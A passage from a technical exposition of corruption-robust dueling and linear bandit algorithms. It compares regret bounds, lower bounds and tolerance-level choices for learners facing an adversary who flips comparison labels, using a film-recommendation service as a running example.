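Regret ≤ 4β√(dTL/κ) + 4dβL/(ακ), where L = log(1 + 2T/λ)

Here L is about 14.5. The first term is about 7.7 million and the second about 29.2 million, for a total of about 37 million. But regret cannot exceed 4 million, so the guarantee is about nine times the trivial limit.

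Even with no flips (C = 0), the same formula gives 6.2 million, which is still above the trivial limit. If the number of flips stays at 1,000, the bound falls below that limit only after about 20 million rounds. The figure of 20,000 quoted earlier is therefore not a prediction of what the service would lose. The theorem establishes how regret grows with T, d and C, but a service that wants to know its likely loss over a million rounds has to measure it.

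### No learner can do better in d, T or C

Di and colleagues also prove that no learner, even one that knows C, can avoid regret of order (d√T + dC)/κ in the worst case. For the C term, they adapt an argument by Bogunovic and colleagues. The adversary hides the best option, as in the earlier example with 20 options, but here there are d options, each with its own feature. One option has a value of 0.25 and the rest have a value of zero. The link function is linear, σ(z) = ½ + z, so the best option wins 75% of its comparisons with the others, and in every other comparison each option wins half the time.

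The adversary makes the best option's first C comparisons look like coin tosses too. If it sees the true labels, it can do this by reversing a third of the best option's wins. This flips one comparison in four, which is well within its budget.

With d = 10 and C = 1,000, the learner fills 5,000 places in the first 2,500 rounds, two per comparison, so at most five options can have appeared in 1,000 or more comparisons. If the best option is one of the other five, the learner has seen only coin tosses and can't tell which option it is. Comparing the other nine options doesn't help, because they share no features with the best one. The best option was missing from at least 1,500 of the rounds, each of which adds 0.5 to the regret, so the regret is at least 750.

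In the proof of the √T term, the learner's options are all the points in a ball, and each of the d weights is slightly positive or slightly negative. In the example the weights are about ±0.00016, so small that the learner can barely determine their signs from a million comparisons. It loses at least d√T/40, or 250. This lower bound grows as d√T, whereas Saha and Gopalan's grows as √(dT). He et al. attribute the same factor of √d between linear-bandit guarantees to whether the number of options is finite or infinite.

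The factor 1/κ comes from a change of scale. Multiplying all values by 1/κ and the link's slope by κ leaves people's answers exactly the same, but makes the loss from every mistake 1/κ times as large. This proves that the factor is unavoidable for a link that has the same slope everywhere. But the sigmoid is flat only where one option is much better than the other, and a learner can take advantage of that.

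### Using the steep part of the sigmoid

As the film service learns, it increasingly compares good films with other good films. The gaps are then small, and the slope of the sigmoid near zero is about 0.25, so each answer gives a lot of information about the gap. RCDB treats every answer as if the slope were κ, its smallest value. For B = 3, κ is 0.0025, which is about a hundred times too small for these comparisons.

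Di and colleagues' second algorithm, RCDB-S, estimates the slope for each comparison. It uses the cautious matrix M to work out the largest gap that the two films could plausibly have, and then takes the slope of the sigmoid at that gap, or κ if that is larger. If the gap is at most 0.5, for example, the slope is at least 0.235. RCDB-S puts these slopes into another matrix in place of κ, and uses the new matrix to decide which pairs to explore. Its regret is of order

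dB^1.5 √T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ)

The √T term no longer contains 1/κ, which grows exponentially with B. The term now grows as B^1.5. If we ignore constants and logarithms, its value for a million rounds falls from 95,000 to 10,000 when B = 1, and from about 4 million to 52,000 when B = 3.

The last term does not depend on T or C. It comes from the early rounds, when the learner can't yet rule out large gaps and may compare films that are in fact far apart. For B = 1 it is about 10,000, which is acceptable. For B = 3 it is about 150 million, and RCDB-S has a better guarantee than RCDB only after more than a billion rounds. The improvement is greatest where the sigmoid is flattest, but it also takes the longest to appear there.

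The C term keeps its 1/κ because a strong adversary can wait for uneven pairs. Suppose it reverses 10 of one film's wins in 100 comparisons. If the two films are equally good, that film's observed share falls from 50% to 40% and the apparent gap changes by 0.4. If that film is better by a true gap of 6, its share falls from 99.8% to 89.8% and the apparent gap changes by 3.8. The service has less reason to show uneven pairs as it learns, but the adversary needs only the ones the service does show.

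This lowers the number of flips the service can tolerate before they add more to the regret bound than learning does. Under RCDB's guarantee, the two contributions are equal when C reaches √T, or 1,000. Under RCDB-S with B = 1, they are equal at about 105 flips, because the learning term is smaller but the flip term is no smaller. At 1,000 flips, the flip term makes up 95,000 of RCDB-S's total bound of about 115,000.

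It is not clear that a learner facing the sigmoid must incur this much regret. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) studies a related problem in which the learner tries one option at a time and its payoff, such as a click, depends on the features through a link function. The learner there also knows C and weights answers by uncertainty, but it builds the local slopes into the weights. This reduces the fixed regret from the early rounds, which grows with 1/κ instead of 1/κ². It also needs only one small update per round, while RCDB solves its equation again over all past comparisons.

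The upper bound of Kim and colleagues still has a factor of 1/κ in the C term, while their lower bound for that term is only dC. Their results are for single options, with regret measured in expected payoffs, so they do not carry over directly to duels. If the gap were similar for duels, the film service with B = 3 and 1,000 flips would have a lower bound of order 10,000 on its extra regret and an upper bound of order 4 million.

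## Why no learner can adapt fully when the adversary sees its choices

All these guarantees require a valid upper limit on C, which the film service would prefer not to have to supply. Against a strong adversary, however, no learner without such a limit can keep regret to about d√T when nobody flips a label and about dC more when somebody does.

Bogunovic and colleagues proved this for linear bandits. If a learner guarantees regret of at most R₀ on clean data, where R₀ is at most T/16, then there is a problem in which corruption of 2R₀ makes its regret grow in proportion to T. So a stronger guarantee on clean data means that less corruption is enough to make the learner fail.

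### Two problems that look the same

The proof compares two bandit problems with two options and no random noise. In the first, option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 and option 2 gives 1/8. Each choice of option 2 adds 1/8 to the regret, so a learner with regret of at most R₀ chooses it at most 8R₀ times.

In the second problem, option 2 is better, with a payoff of 3/8, but the adversary lowers that payoff to 1/8 whenever the learner picks option 2. The learner observes the same payoffs as in the first problem, so it again picks option 2 at most 8R₀ times. Each change uses 1/4 unit of the adversary's budget, for a total of at most 2R₀. The learner picks option 1 in all other rounds, which make up at least half of the run, and loses 1/8 each time.

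He and colleagues later extended the argument from two features to d. Option 1 now gives a reward of 1/4, and each of the other d − 1 options gives 1/8. A learner with clean regret R₀ can try the other options only about 8R₀ times in total, so it tries at least one of them no more than 8R₀/(d − 1) times on average. The adversary only has to hide that option, and a budget of order R₀/d is enough. If the clean regret is d√T, this budget is √T, or about 1,000 in the film example, however many features there are. They also repair a detail of the earlier proof, in which the two problems have different features, so a learner could tell them apart at the start. In the new proof, only the hidden weights differ.

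### A proof for duels

Di and colleagues cite this theorem for dueling bandits, although it concerns numerical payoffs. Because people disagree even when they answer honestly, adapting the theorem to duels also requires the adversary to imitate that disagreement.

Take two options whose values differ by Δ, and the linear link σ(x) = 1/2 + x.

- In world A, option 1 is better. It wins a comparison with option 2 with probability 1/2 + Δ, and nobody flips any labels.
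- In world B, option 2 is better, so option 1 honestly wins with probability 1/2 − Δ. An adversary flips some of the labels.

A duel is mixed if it compares option 1 with option 2. When the learner compares an option with itself, the label is a coin toss in both worlds, and the adversary doesn't change it. When option 2 wins a mixed duel, the adversary flips the label with probability 2Δ/(1/2 + Δ). Since option 2 wins with probability 1/2 + Δ, the adversary flips the labels of a fraction 2Δ of mixed duels. This raises option 1's observed share of wins from 1/2 − Δ to 1/2 + Δ, its value in world A.

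The learner's choices depend only on the labels it has seen and its own random draws. These have the same distribution in the two worlds, so its choices do too. The table shows how much regret each kind of duel adds.

| Duel | Regret in world A | Regret in world B |
|---|---|---|
| option 1 with itself | 0 | 2Δ |
| mixed | Δ | Δ |
| option 2 with itself | 2Δ | 0 |

Every row adds up to 2Δ, so the expected regrets in the two worlds add up to 2ΔT. If the regret in world A is at most R₀, the regret in world B is at least 2ΔT − R₀.

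Every mixed duel adds Δ to the regret in world A, so the learner makes at most R₀/Δ mixed duels on average. It makes equally many in world B, where the adversary flips a fraction 2Δ of them. The expected number of flips is therefore at most 2Δ × R₀/Δ = 2R₀. This bound does not depend on the gap Δ, because a smaller gap allows more mixed duels but requires the adversary to flip a smaller fraction of them.

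For example, let Δ = 1/4, T = 1,000,000 and R₀ = 5,000. In world A, option 1 wins 75% of mixed duels, and the learner can choose at most 20,000 of them to keep its regret within R₀. In world B, the adversary flips two thirds of option 2's wins, and so the labels of half of all mixed duels. It flips at most 10,000 labels on average, or 1% of the total, yet the learner's regret is at least 495,000 out of a possible 500,000.

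The learner gets no benefit from changing when it plays its 20,000 mixed duels, even if it saves most of these duels for checks at random times, because a strong adversary corrupts no labels until a mixed duel comes up.

### Other links and more options

With the sigmoid, the adversary needs even fewer flips. It has to flip a fraction σ(Δ) − σ(−Δ) of the mixed duels, which is at most Δ/2, so R₀/2 flips are enough on average. In the earlier example with a 60–40 split, the gap is 0.405, so a learner with clean regret of 5,000 can play at most about 12,300 mixed duels. The adversary flips a fifth of them, about 2,500 labels, and causes a regret of at least 806,000.

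More options also make the adversary's task easier, as in He and colleagues' version. Suppose there are ten options, again with the linear link. In world A, option 1 is worth 1/4 and the other nine are worth 0. A learner with regret of 5,000 can show those nine at most 20,000 times in total, so it shows at least one of them at most about 2,200 times. In world B, that option is worth 1/2. The adversary can hide this higher value by flipping the labels of half the duels between that option and any other, which takes about 1,100 flips.

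These budgets suffice against any learner with the given clean regret, but a particular learner may fail with far fewer flips. In the opening example, disguising the better film in every comparison the elimination learner made would take about 300 flips, but 37 were enough to mislead it.

### From expected flips to a fixed budget

The corruption count C limits the number of flips in every run, but the adversary in the proof only keeps the average number below 2R₀, so it might need more in an unlucky run. This problem doesn't arise in Bogunovic and colleagues' proof, because without noise each change uses the same known amount of budget.

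One solution is to make the adversary stop once it has used up a budget of 4R₀ flips. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds twice its average at most half the time. So in at least half of all runs, the budget is large enough and the learner sees what it would have seen in world A. The regret from those runs alone makes the average regret in world B at least ΔT − R₀. In the example with Δ = 1/4, an adversary that never flips more than 20,000 labels causes an average regret of at least 245,000.

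He et al. use Markov's inequality to bound how often the learner tries the hidden option. In a proof about their own algorithm's weaknesses, Kim et al. use the inequality as it is used here, to replace an unlimited adversary with one that has a budget.

Many guarantees, including Di and colleagues', hold with high probability instead of on average, and for these the extra factor of two almost disappears. Suppose that, with probability 1 − δ, the learner's clean regret is at most 5,000, so it makes at most 20,000 mixed duels. The adversary flips each of them with probability 1/2. If there are 20,000, the number of flips averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 70, and a budget of 10,300 is too small in fewer than one run in 50,000. The regret is then at least 495,000 with probability very close to 1 − δ.

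### Why the labels cannot reveal C

The proof shows that a learner cannot, in general, solve the problem by estimating C from its data and using the estimate as a known bound. The number of flips is zero in world A and about 10,000 in world B, but the learner's record of pairs and labels has the same distribution in both, and so does any estimate calculated from that record. An estimate that is usually high enough for world B is therefore usually far too high for world A.

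Looking for suspicious answers runs into the same difficulty. In world B, option 2 still wins a quarter of the observed mixed duels, scattered at random, just as it would if a quarter of honest viewers preferred it. The adversary can hide its flips among the honest disagreement that the link function allows for. Careless flips might well show up, for example as a long run of identical answers, but a learner can't rely on the adversary being careless.

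If the adversary's budget is limited, more comparisons would eventually separate the two worlds, because option 2 starts to win 75% of mixed duels once the budget runs out. But a learner that doesn't know the budget can't tell whether this will still happen, and in world A it never does. Each further comparison in world A adds Δ to the regret, so a learner with low clean regret has to stop comparing after a while. It needs some information besides the labels to tell the worlds apart without this extra regret.

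### How a known bound helps

If the learner knows that C is zero in world A and 10,000 in world B, it can behave differently in the two worlds, so the proof no longer works.

The learner with a widened radius, described earlier, is an example of how to use this information. Suppose again that Δ = 1/4 and there are a million rounds. With a bound of zero, the learner needs about 240 comparisons in world A to drop option 2, and its regret is about 60.

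In world B, with a bound of 10,000, the radius includes an extra 10,000/n after n comparisons. The adversary can make option 1 win 75% of the first 20,000 mixed duels, but this uses up its flips. The radius is still over 0.5 at that point, so the learner keeps comparing and collects honest answers. It drops option 1 after about 84,500 comparisons, with a regret of about 21,000 instead of 495,000.

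As before, this protection increases the learner's regret even when nobody attacks. If the learner allows for 10,000 flips in world A, it needs about 43,200 comparisons to settle on option 1, and its regret rises from about 60 to about 10,800. A better algorithm could reduce this regret, but not to zero. About 2R₀ flips can ruin a learner with clean regret R₀, so a learner that withstands C flips must have a clean regret of at least about C/2 on some problem, which is about 5,000 for 10,000 flips.

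A learner without a bound faces the same choice but doesn't know how much corruption to guard against. It can stop comparing early and be vulnerable, or keep comparing and incur regret that may be unnecessary. A learner that knows C can limit this extra regret to what guarding against C corrupted labels requires.

### Trading clean regret for tolerance

Bogunovic and colleagues noted that a learner might tolerate more corruption if it accepted higher regret on clean data. Wang and colleagues worked out this tradeoff for ordinary bandits. They consider learners whose regret on clean data is of order T^α, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1.

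Suppose such a learner has an additive guarantee of order T^α + C^β. By the theorem, a corruption budget C of order T^α can make its regret proportional to T. At C = T^α, the guarantee is T^α + T^(αβ), which covers that regret only if αβ is at least 1. So β must be at least 1/α, which makes the corruption term at least C^(1/α).

In a multiplicative guarantee, C multiplies the term that grows with T, as in T^α × C^β. The same substitution gives T^(α + αβ), so β must be at least 1/α − 1. The best possible guarantee of this form is T^α × C^(1/α − 1).

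The table gives the best that each form allows for a million rounds, ignoring constants and the number of options.

| α | Clean regret T^α | Additive term for 1,000 flips | Multiplicative bound for 1,000 flips | Flips that can cause regret of order T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 31,600 | 316,000 | 10,000 |
| 3/4 | 31,600 | 10,000 | 316,000 | 31,600 |
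| 9/10 | 251,000 | 2,150 | 541,000 | 251,000 |

The first row gives the C² term mentioned earlier. Raising α to 2/3 makes the clean regret ten times as large and allows ten times as many flips. At α = 9/10 the learner can withstand a lot of tampering, but it loses about a quarter of the value at stake even if nobody tampers.

The trade is harsher for learners whose clean regret is of order log T, which is common when the best option leads by a fixed gap. A corruption budget of order log T is enough to make these learners fail. Wang and colleagues point out that no learner can therefore guarantee regret of the form "a power of log T plus a power of C" against a strong adversary with an unknown budget. Such guarantees do exist against weak adversaries.

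### Limits of the theorem

The theorem restricts only learners with low clean regret. A learner that makes a mixed duel in every round has a regret of ΔT in both worlds, or 250,000 in the example, and no number of flips can increase it. He and colleagues note that a learner between these extremes, with a clean regret of order T^0.75, may still have an average regret per round that goes to zero when C is above √T.

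Small numbers of flips do not necessarily add much regret either. The derivation of the C² term uses only the value of C at which regret becomes proportional to T, so it provides little information about smaller values. Bogunovic and colleagues show that for C up to about T^(1/4), ignoring logarithms, the best achievable regret is of the same order whether or not the learner knows C. For a million rounds, this is about 32 flips. Some learners keep their clean rate for up to about √T flips, where the C² term would suggest higher regret.

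The theorem also depends on the adversary seeing the pair before it decides whether to corrupt the label. If the learner makes its mixed duels at random times, a weak adversary would have to prepare about 500,000 reversals instead of 10,000 to produce the same labels in world B.

Not knowing C can increase regret even against a weak adversary, although the known increase is much smaller. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who sets a price in each round without knowing what the product is worth to buyers. It compares a clean problem in which the product is worth 1/2 with a corrupted one in which it is worth 1. The seller can tell them apart only by setting a price above 1/2, which in the clean problem loses a sale worth 1/2. A seller with low regret in the clean problem rarely sets such prices, so an adversary that knows the algorithm can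 plan its attack around an interval in which they are likely to be few. Therefore, no seller who lacks a bound on C can guarantee regret of order C + log T with probability 1 − 1/T, even if the seller randomizes and the adversary fixes every attack in advance. This rules out one very strong guarantee, but the regret can still be far below T.

The most recent algorithms for strong adversaries still take C as an input. Di and Gu's learner handles linear bandits in which the true payoffs may also change from round to round, and its regret with K options is of order √(dT log K) + dC. Linear bandits with fixed payoffs are a special case of this problem, so the same limit applies to any learner for the broader problem that isn't given a bound on C.

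## Choosing a tolerance level when the count is unknown

RCDB, the learner for duels that weights answers by uncertainty, needs a value for C before the first round. A film service that doesn't know C can pick a tolerance level C̄, the number of flips it wants to withstand, and run RCDB as if C̄ were a known bound on C. He and colleagues proposed this approach for linear bandits, and Di and colleagues adopted it for duels.

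He et al. call C̄ an estimate of C, which is a little misleading because the learner fixes C̄ in advance and never revises it. The learner could not use the labels to revise it either, since a strong adversary can make a corrupted problem look exactly like a clean one.

### What the level guarantees

Di and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to logarithms:

- if C is at most C̄, the regret is of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ
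- if C is larger than C̄, the regret is of order T, which is true of any learner.

The first part follows from the proof for known C, which uses C only as an upper limit. The bound therefore depends on C̄ rather than the actual number of flips. Kim and colleagues make the same point about their learner for single options, where overestimating the count raises the bound but leaves the proof valid.

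With C̄ = √T, the second term is d√T, the same as the first. The bound is then twice what it would be without protection, but grows at the same rate. This is why He and colleagues suggest √T as a default. Setting it requires a rough estimate of how long the service will run, but no information about the adversary.

The table gives the leading rates for the film service, with d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and κ.

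| Actual flips C | C known exactly | C̄ = 1,000 | C̄ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | no guarantee | 110,000 |

For a sigmoid link and values between −1 and 1, dividing by κ multiplies every number by about 9.5 but doesn't change how the columns compare.

As T grows, a tolerance of √T covers a smaller share of the labels. It is 0.1% of a million labels but only 0.01% of 100 million, so an attacker who controls a fixed share of the votes eventually exceeds it. To withstand a script that casts 1% of all votes, the service needs C̄ = T/100, and the term dC̄ is then 0.1 per round however long the service runs. The bound no longer guarantees that the average regret goes to zero, although 0.1 per round is still far below the maximum of 4.

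### Too high and too low

Setting the tolerance level C̄ ten times too high makes one term of the bound ten times as large, but the bound no longer applies if C̄ is ten times too low.

If the number of flips exceeds C̄, the radius β can be too small for the proof. With C̄ = 1,000 and the settings used earlier, β is about 52, of which 9.8 allows for flips. But 10,000 flips can move the estimate by up to 98, so the proof would need a radius of about 139, while the learner still uses 52.

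The true weights may now lie outside the radius. In the proof for known C, the regret in a round was at most 2βu(a, b), where u(a, b) is the uncertainty about the pair shown. Repeating those steps with a required radius of 139 and an actual radius of 52 leaves an extra term:

regret in a round ≤ 2 × 52 × u(a, b) + (139 − 52) × [u(a\*, a) + u(a\*, b)]

The first part still adds up to a moderate total, because showing a pair reduces the uncertainty about it. The second part contains the uncertainty about the best film a\*, which may never fall, because a misled learner may not show that film again. If the two uncertainties stay at 0.02 each, the extra term is about 3.5 in every round.

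The same inequality suggests that regret doesn't jump to its maximum at the 1,001st flip, even though the theorem no longer applies. With 1,100 flips, the radius is too small by about 1. If the uncertainties are again 0.02, the extra term is about 0.04 per round, or 39,000 over the run. That is more than the learner's leading rate of 20,000 but far below the worst possible regret of 4 million.

Setting the level too high leaves the radius at 52 but slows the learner down. In the earlier single-feature example, a learner set up for 10,000 flips needs about 20 million comparisons before it gives new answers full weight, compared with 198,000 at a level of 1,000. After a million comparisons, it still gives each new answer a weight of about 0.05.

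We can roughly compare these two levels by treating the leading rates as actual losses. Raising C̄ from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 90,000 to the loss. With the lower level, an attack of between 1,000 and 10,000 flips could add up to 4 million. The higher level therefore has the lower expected loss if the chance of such an attack is above roughly 2%. The true constants would change this figure, and the real threshold is probably higher because most attackers would do less than the maximum damage. Still, a service that thinks an attack of this size is a serious possibility should choose the higher level.

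### Guesses that fall over time

A fixed tolerance level C̄ is either high enough to cover the attack or it isn't. Wang and colleagues call this a "robust-or-not" separation and try to make it more gradual for ordinary bandits with K options. One of their two methods builds on an idea from Bogunovic and colleagues, who start with a high guess at the number of flips and lower it during the run.

Both methods divide the run into phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase the learner tries the remaining options and estimates their values from that phase alone. It then widens its radius to allow for the current guess and drops the options that still look clearly worse. Flips from earlier phases do not affect the new estimates, but the learner never brings back an option it has dropped.

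Wang and colleagues' version is PE-WR (phase elimination with wide confidence radius). With ten options and a million rounds, its guess is 100 for the first 41,000 rounds, then falls to 64, 32, 16 and 8 in successive phases, and is 4 for the last 345,000 rounds.

Lowering the guess does little harm, even if the adversary has more flips left than the new guess allows for, because the phases are long by then. Suppose the adversary has 40 flips. The guess first falls below 40 after about 82,000 rounds, and in the next phase the learner tries every remaining option at least 8,192 times. Forty flips would change an average over that many tries by less than 0.005. The learner might discard the best option, but only if another option that is almost as good survives.

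If C is below the initial guess, the guess falls below C only once each option gets at least about T/(4C) tries per phase. The flips can then shift an average by at most about 4C²/T. A loss of this size in each of T rounds adds up to order C², which explains the square in Wang and colleagues' full bound of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithms.

An adversary that knows the schedule should wait until the guess is below the true budget, because before then the learner is still too cautious to drop anything. In their experiments, Bogunovic and colleagues therefore begin the attack on their own method in the first phase where this happens.

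Their method uses d features, and its regret over T rounds with C flipped labels is of order √(dT) + d^1.5 × C + C². The constants are large. The theorem applies only for C up to √T/(4d(log log d + 18) log T), which is less than 0.1 for ten features and a million rounds. With ten features, it covers a single flip only after more than 200 million rounds. Another version of the bound holds for every C but multiplies C² by d²(log T)². For ten features, a million rounds and ten flips, that term is about 1.9 million, while the most the learner could lose is 2 million.

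### Running several levels at once

Wang and colleagues' other method, MS-SE-WR, runs 20 copies of SE-WR-Stop with tolerance levels of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to about a million. SE-WR-Stop is the elimination learner for known C that stops trying to separate near-ties after a preset number of tries. In each round, a selection algorithm picks one copy to make the choice, and over time it favours the copies that earn more reward. If C is 1,000, the ideal copy has a tolerance level of 1,024.

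The selector gets results only from the copy it picks, so finding the right copy adds a lot of regret. In one of the two resulting bounds, the part of the regret that depends on C is squared. Wang and colleagues therefore start from a version of SE-WR-Stop whose regret is of order √(KT(log T + C)). For known C this is usually worse than the additive version's √(KT) + KC, but it grows only with the square root of C. Depending on the selector, MS-SE-WR has regret of order KC√T or √(KC) × T^(2/3). Starting from the additive version would have made the first bound KC²√T.

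These two bounds deserve more caution than the one for PE-WR. The selectors draw a copy at random and give extra weight to results from copies they rarely pick. Di and Gu warn that a strong adversary can exploit this kind of weighting. PE-WR doesn't choose at random, so it avoids this weakness.

### A fixed level already does as well

All these bounds weaken gradually as C grows. A bound with a C² term guarantees nothing once C reaches √T, because C² then reaches T and regret can't exceed the number of rounds times the largest loss per round. RCDB with C̄ = √T loses its guarantee at the same point, but its bound stays flat until then instead of growing with C.

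To check whether the climb is worthwhile, we can compare it with using a fixed level. With a fixed level of √(T/K), SE-WR-Stop has regret at most of order √(KT) + K√(T/K) = 2√(KT) for every C up to that level. PE-WR's KC² term reaches T when C equals that same level. The next table compares the bounds for ten options and a million rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. "None" means that the bound is at least 1,000,000, the most the learner could lose, or that C exceeds the fixed level.

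| Learner | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 300 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-WR-Stop, fixed level 316 | 6,300 | 6,300 | 6,300 | 6,300 | none |
| PE-WR | 3,200 | 4,200 | 103,000 | 903,000 | none |
| MS-SE-WR, KC√T | 10,000 | 100,000 | none | none | none |
| SE-WR-Stop, fixed level 3,160 | 34,800 | 34,800 | 34,800 | 34,800 | 34,800 |
| MS-SE-WR, √(KC) × T^(2/3) | 31,600 | 100,000 | 316,000 | 548,000 | none |

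PE-WR has the better bound for fewer than about 18 flips, by at most a factor of two. Beyond that, the fixed level is better, by a factor of 16 at 100 flips and over 140 at 300. The second form of MS-SE-WR has a worse rate on clean data, so a fair comparison uses a fixed level with about the same bound on clean data, which is 3,160. This fixed level also has the better bound from ten flips onwards.

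The same holds for Bogunovic and colleagues' method. Their version for known C has regret of order √(dT) + d^1.5 × C. Fixing the tolerance level at √T/d, which is 100 in the film example, makes the second term equal to the first, so the total is 2√(dT). Apart from logarithms and constants, this fixed level covers the same range of C as their falling schedule, and its regret has no C² term.

This conclusion follows from the published bounds. Part of it comes from He and colleagues, who note that their fixed level √T gives a smaller bound than Bogunovic and colleagues' schedule over a wider range of C. Bogunovic and colleagues had left open whether a learner that doesn't know C must lose more than the clean rate when C lies between T^(1/4) and √T. The fixed level shows that it need not. The comparison with PE-WR and MS-SE-WR follows by arithmetic from Wang and colleagues' theorems.

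Upper bounds don't show which learner loses less in practice, and PE-WR may do much better than KC² against a clumsy attacker. But a service that wants a guarantee against a strong adversary gains little from the more complicated methods. The choice is easier for the film service, because RCDB with a fixed level handles both duels and features, and PE-WR and MS-SE-WR handle neither.

### In what sense RCDB is optimal

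Di and colleagues describe their result as optimal when the number of flips is unknown. This holds among learners with the same clean regret as RCDB, and He and colleagues state the claim for linear bandits with the same restriction.

For any target clean regret R between d√T and T, setting C̄ = R/d gives the learner clean regret of order R and lets it withstand R/d flips. By the impossibility theorem, corruption of order R/d is enough to make any learner with clean regret R fail. So no learner with that clean regret can withstand more flips, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

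The film service can therefore set C̄ by deciding how much clean regret to accept. If it accepts T^0.75, about 31,600, it can withstand about 3,160 flips. If it accepts 100,000, it can withstand 10,000. This tradeoff also explains why the regret in the last column of the first table is the same whether there are no flips or 10,000. Any learner that withstands 10,000 flips must have a clean regret of order 100,000 on some problem, so no algorithm can combine the protection of that column with the clean regret of the one before it.

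The theorem does not determine which tolerance level, C̄, the service should choose. Di and colleagues emphasise C̄ = √T because it keeps the clean rate near its minimum, but that setting is wrong for a service that expects 5,000 flipped labels, even if it is called optimal.

The claim is also weaker for the sigmoid than for links in general. If the link has slope κ everywhere, the adversary needs to flip only a small share of the informative duels, and the impossibility argument takes effect at about κR/d flips. RCDB's clean regret R is d√T/κ, so this comes to √T flips, which matches the number RCDB tolerates. With the sigmoid, a small difference in value between two films changes the answers more, so hiding it takes more flips. The argument then takes effect only at about R/d flips, which is √T/κ for RCDB. For values between −1 and 1 that is about 9,500 flips, whereas RCDB with the default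 level withstands 1,000. The impossibility theorem therefore does not rule out a learner that has the same clean guarantee and withstands several times as many flips.

RCDB-S, the version that exploits the steep part of the sigmoid, doesn't fill this gap because the default tolerance level of √T is too high for it. For the same range of values, its clean rate stays unchanged only up to a tolerance level of about 105.

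### Newer guarantees still need the number

The learner that Di and Gu published in October 2026 handles true payoffs that change from round to round, and it also needs C in advance.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues proved the best earlier bound, of order √(d³T) + dC, and asked whether d√T + dC was possible. Di and Gu prove that it is. For ten features (d) and a million rounds (T), their bound lowers the first term from about 31,600 to 10,000. With only 100 options, the first term falls to about 6,800. The flip term dC is the best possible in both cases, up to logarithmic factors.

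The method handles a continuous range of options by first replacing it with a fine grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of features, so the result shows what is achievable but doesn't give a practical algorithm. Whether an efficient algorithm exists is still an open question.

The algorithm uses the budget C to set a bonus for each option. Each option has a radius that limits how far one unit of corruption can move its estimated payoff, and the learner adds a multiple of that radius to the estimate. The multiple must be at least 3C, plus an allowance for chance, so that the bonus outweighs any change the adversary can make to the estimates. A service could use a chosen C̄ in place of C here too. The bonus would then cover any attack up to C̄ and add regret of order dC̄, but a larger attack could outweigh it.

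## Adapting to an unknown count when the adversary must move first

A weak adversary has to prepare its false answers before the learner draws its choice, which removes most of the value of knowing C. With K options and no features, a learner that doesn't know C can keep the extra regret to order C, and even a learner that knows C exactly can't do better.

Gupta and colleagues prove the lower limit in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* using two options, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. In each of the first 2,000 rounds, the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two payoffs if it lands heads, which corrupts about 1,000 rounds. During these 2,000 rounds the options look identical, so the learner picks the worse one about half the time and loses about 1,000 in payoff. Knowing C would tell the learner how long to distrust the payoffs, but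 not which option is better. Agarwal and colleagues give a similar proof for duels.

The upper limit depends on the learner choosing at random. Suppose the learner picks an option in a random 1% of 100,000 rounds, or about 1,000 times. If a weak adversary falsifies that option's payoff in 1,000 rounds, the learner picks the option in only about 10 of them. The option's average then shifts by about 0.01, while a strong adversary could shift it by up to 1.

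### Fast copies and slow copies

Lykouris and colleagues built the first learner of this kind. For T rounds, it runs about log₂ T copies of an elimination learner in parallel (about 20 for a million rounds). In each round it draws copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and only that copy picks an option and updates its averages. Every copy's confidence radius allows for the same small amount of corruption, of order log T.

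If the learner rarely draws a copy, little corruption reaches it. The table shows the average outcome when the adversary corrupts 1,000 of a million rounds.

| Copy | Probability of drawing it | Rounds in charge | Corrupted rounds it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 500,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 250,000 | 250 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 31,250 | 31 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 977 | 1 |
| 15 | 1/32,768 | 31 | 0.03 |

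The first copy learns fastest but is the most vulnerable to corrupted labels. The tenth is slow but nearly free of corruption, so it can correct the others. Whenever a copy eliminates an option, all the faster copies eliminate it too. If a faster copy then has no options left, the learner plays one that a slower copy has not eliminated.

Suppose one of two options gives a reward of 1 in 90% of rounds and the other in 10%. In the first 1,000 rounds, the adversary makes the good option always give 0 and the bad one always give 1. With the published radius and 95% confidence, the first copy drops the good option after about 650 rounds. The second copy has too little data to drop anything before the attack ends, and true rewards then begin to outweigh the false ones. After about 5,000 rounds, the second copy drops the bad option, which leaves the first copy with no options, and the learner switches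 to the good option. The total regret is a few thousand. An ordinary elimination learner would have had a regret of about 800,000.

The guarantee has to cover cleverer attacks, so it relies on the tenth copy. That copy needs to try each option about 230 times to tell these two apart, which takes about 480,000 rounds because it chooses the option in only one of every 1,024. If one option gave a reward of 1 in 60% of rounds and the other in 40%, it would take more than five million rounds. The corruption count therefore multiplies the time the learner needs to find the best option, and the regret bound is roughly KC times the bound without corruption.

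### From a multiplicative to an additive cost

Gupta and colleagues replaced the copies with a single learner called BARBAR, for "Bad Arms get Recourse" ("arm" is another word for option). It never eliminates an option for good. The run consists of epochs of increasing length, and in each epoch BARBAR does the following:

1. It takes the gap Δ̂ between each option and the best one, as estimated in the previous epoch.
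2. It plans λ/Δ̂² tries of each option, where λ is a large constant times a logarithm. An option that looks 0.5 worse than the best gets 4λ tries, and one that looks 0.1 worse gets 100λ.
3. It spreads these tries over the epoch at random.
4. It estimates the gaps again, using only the average payoffs from this epoch and the previous estimates.

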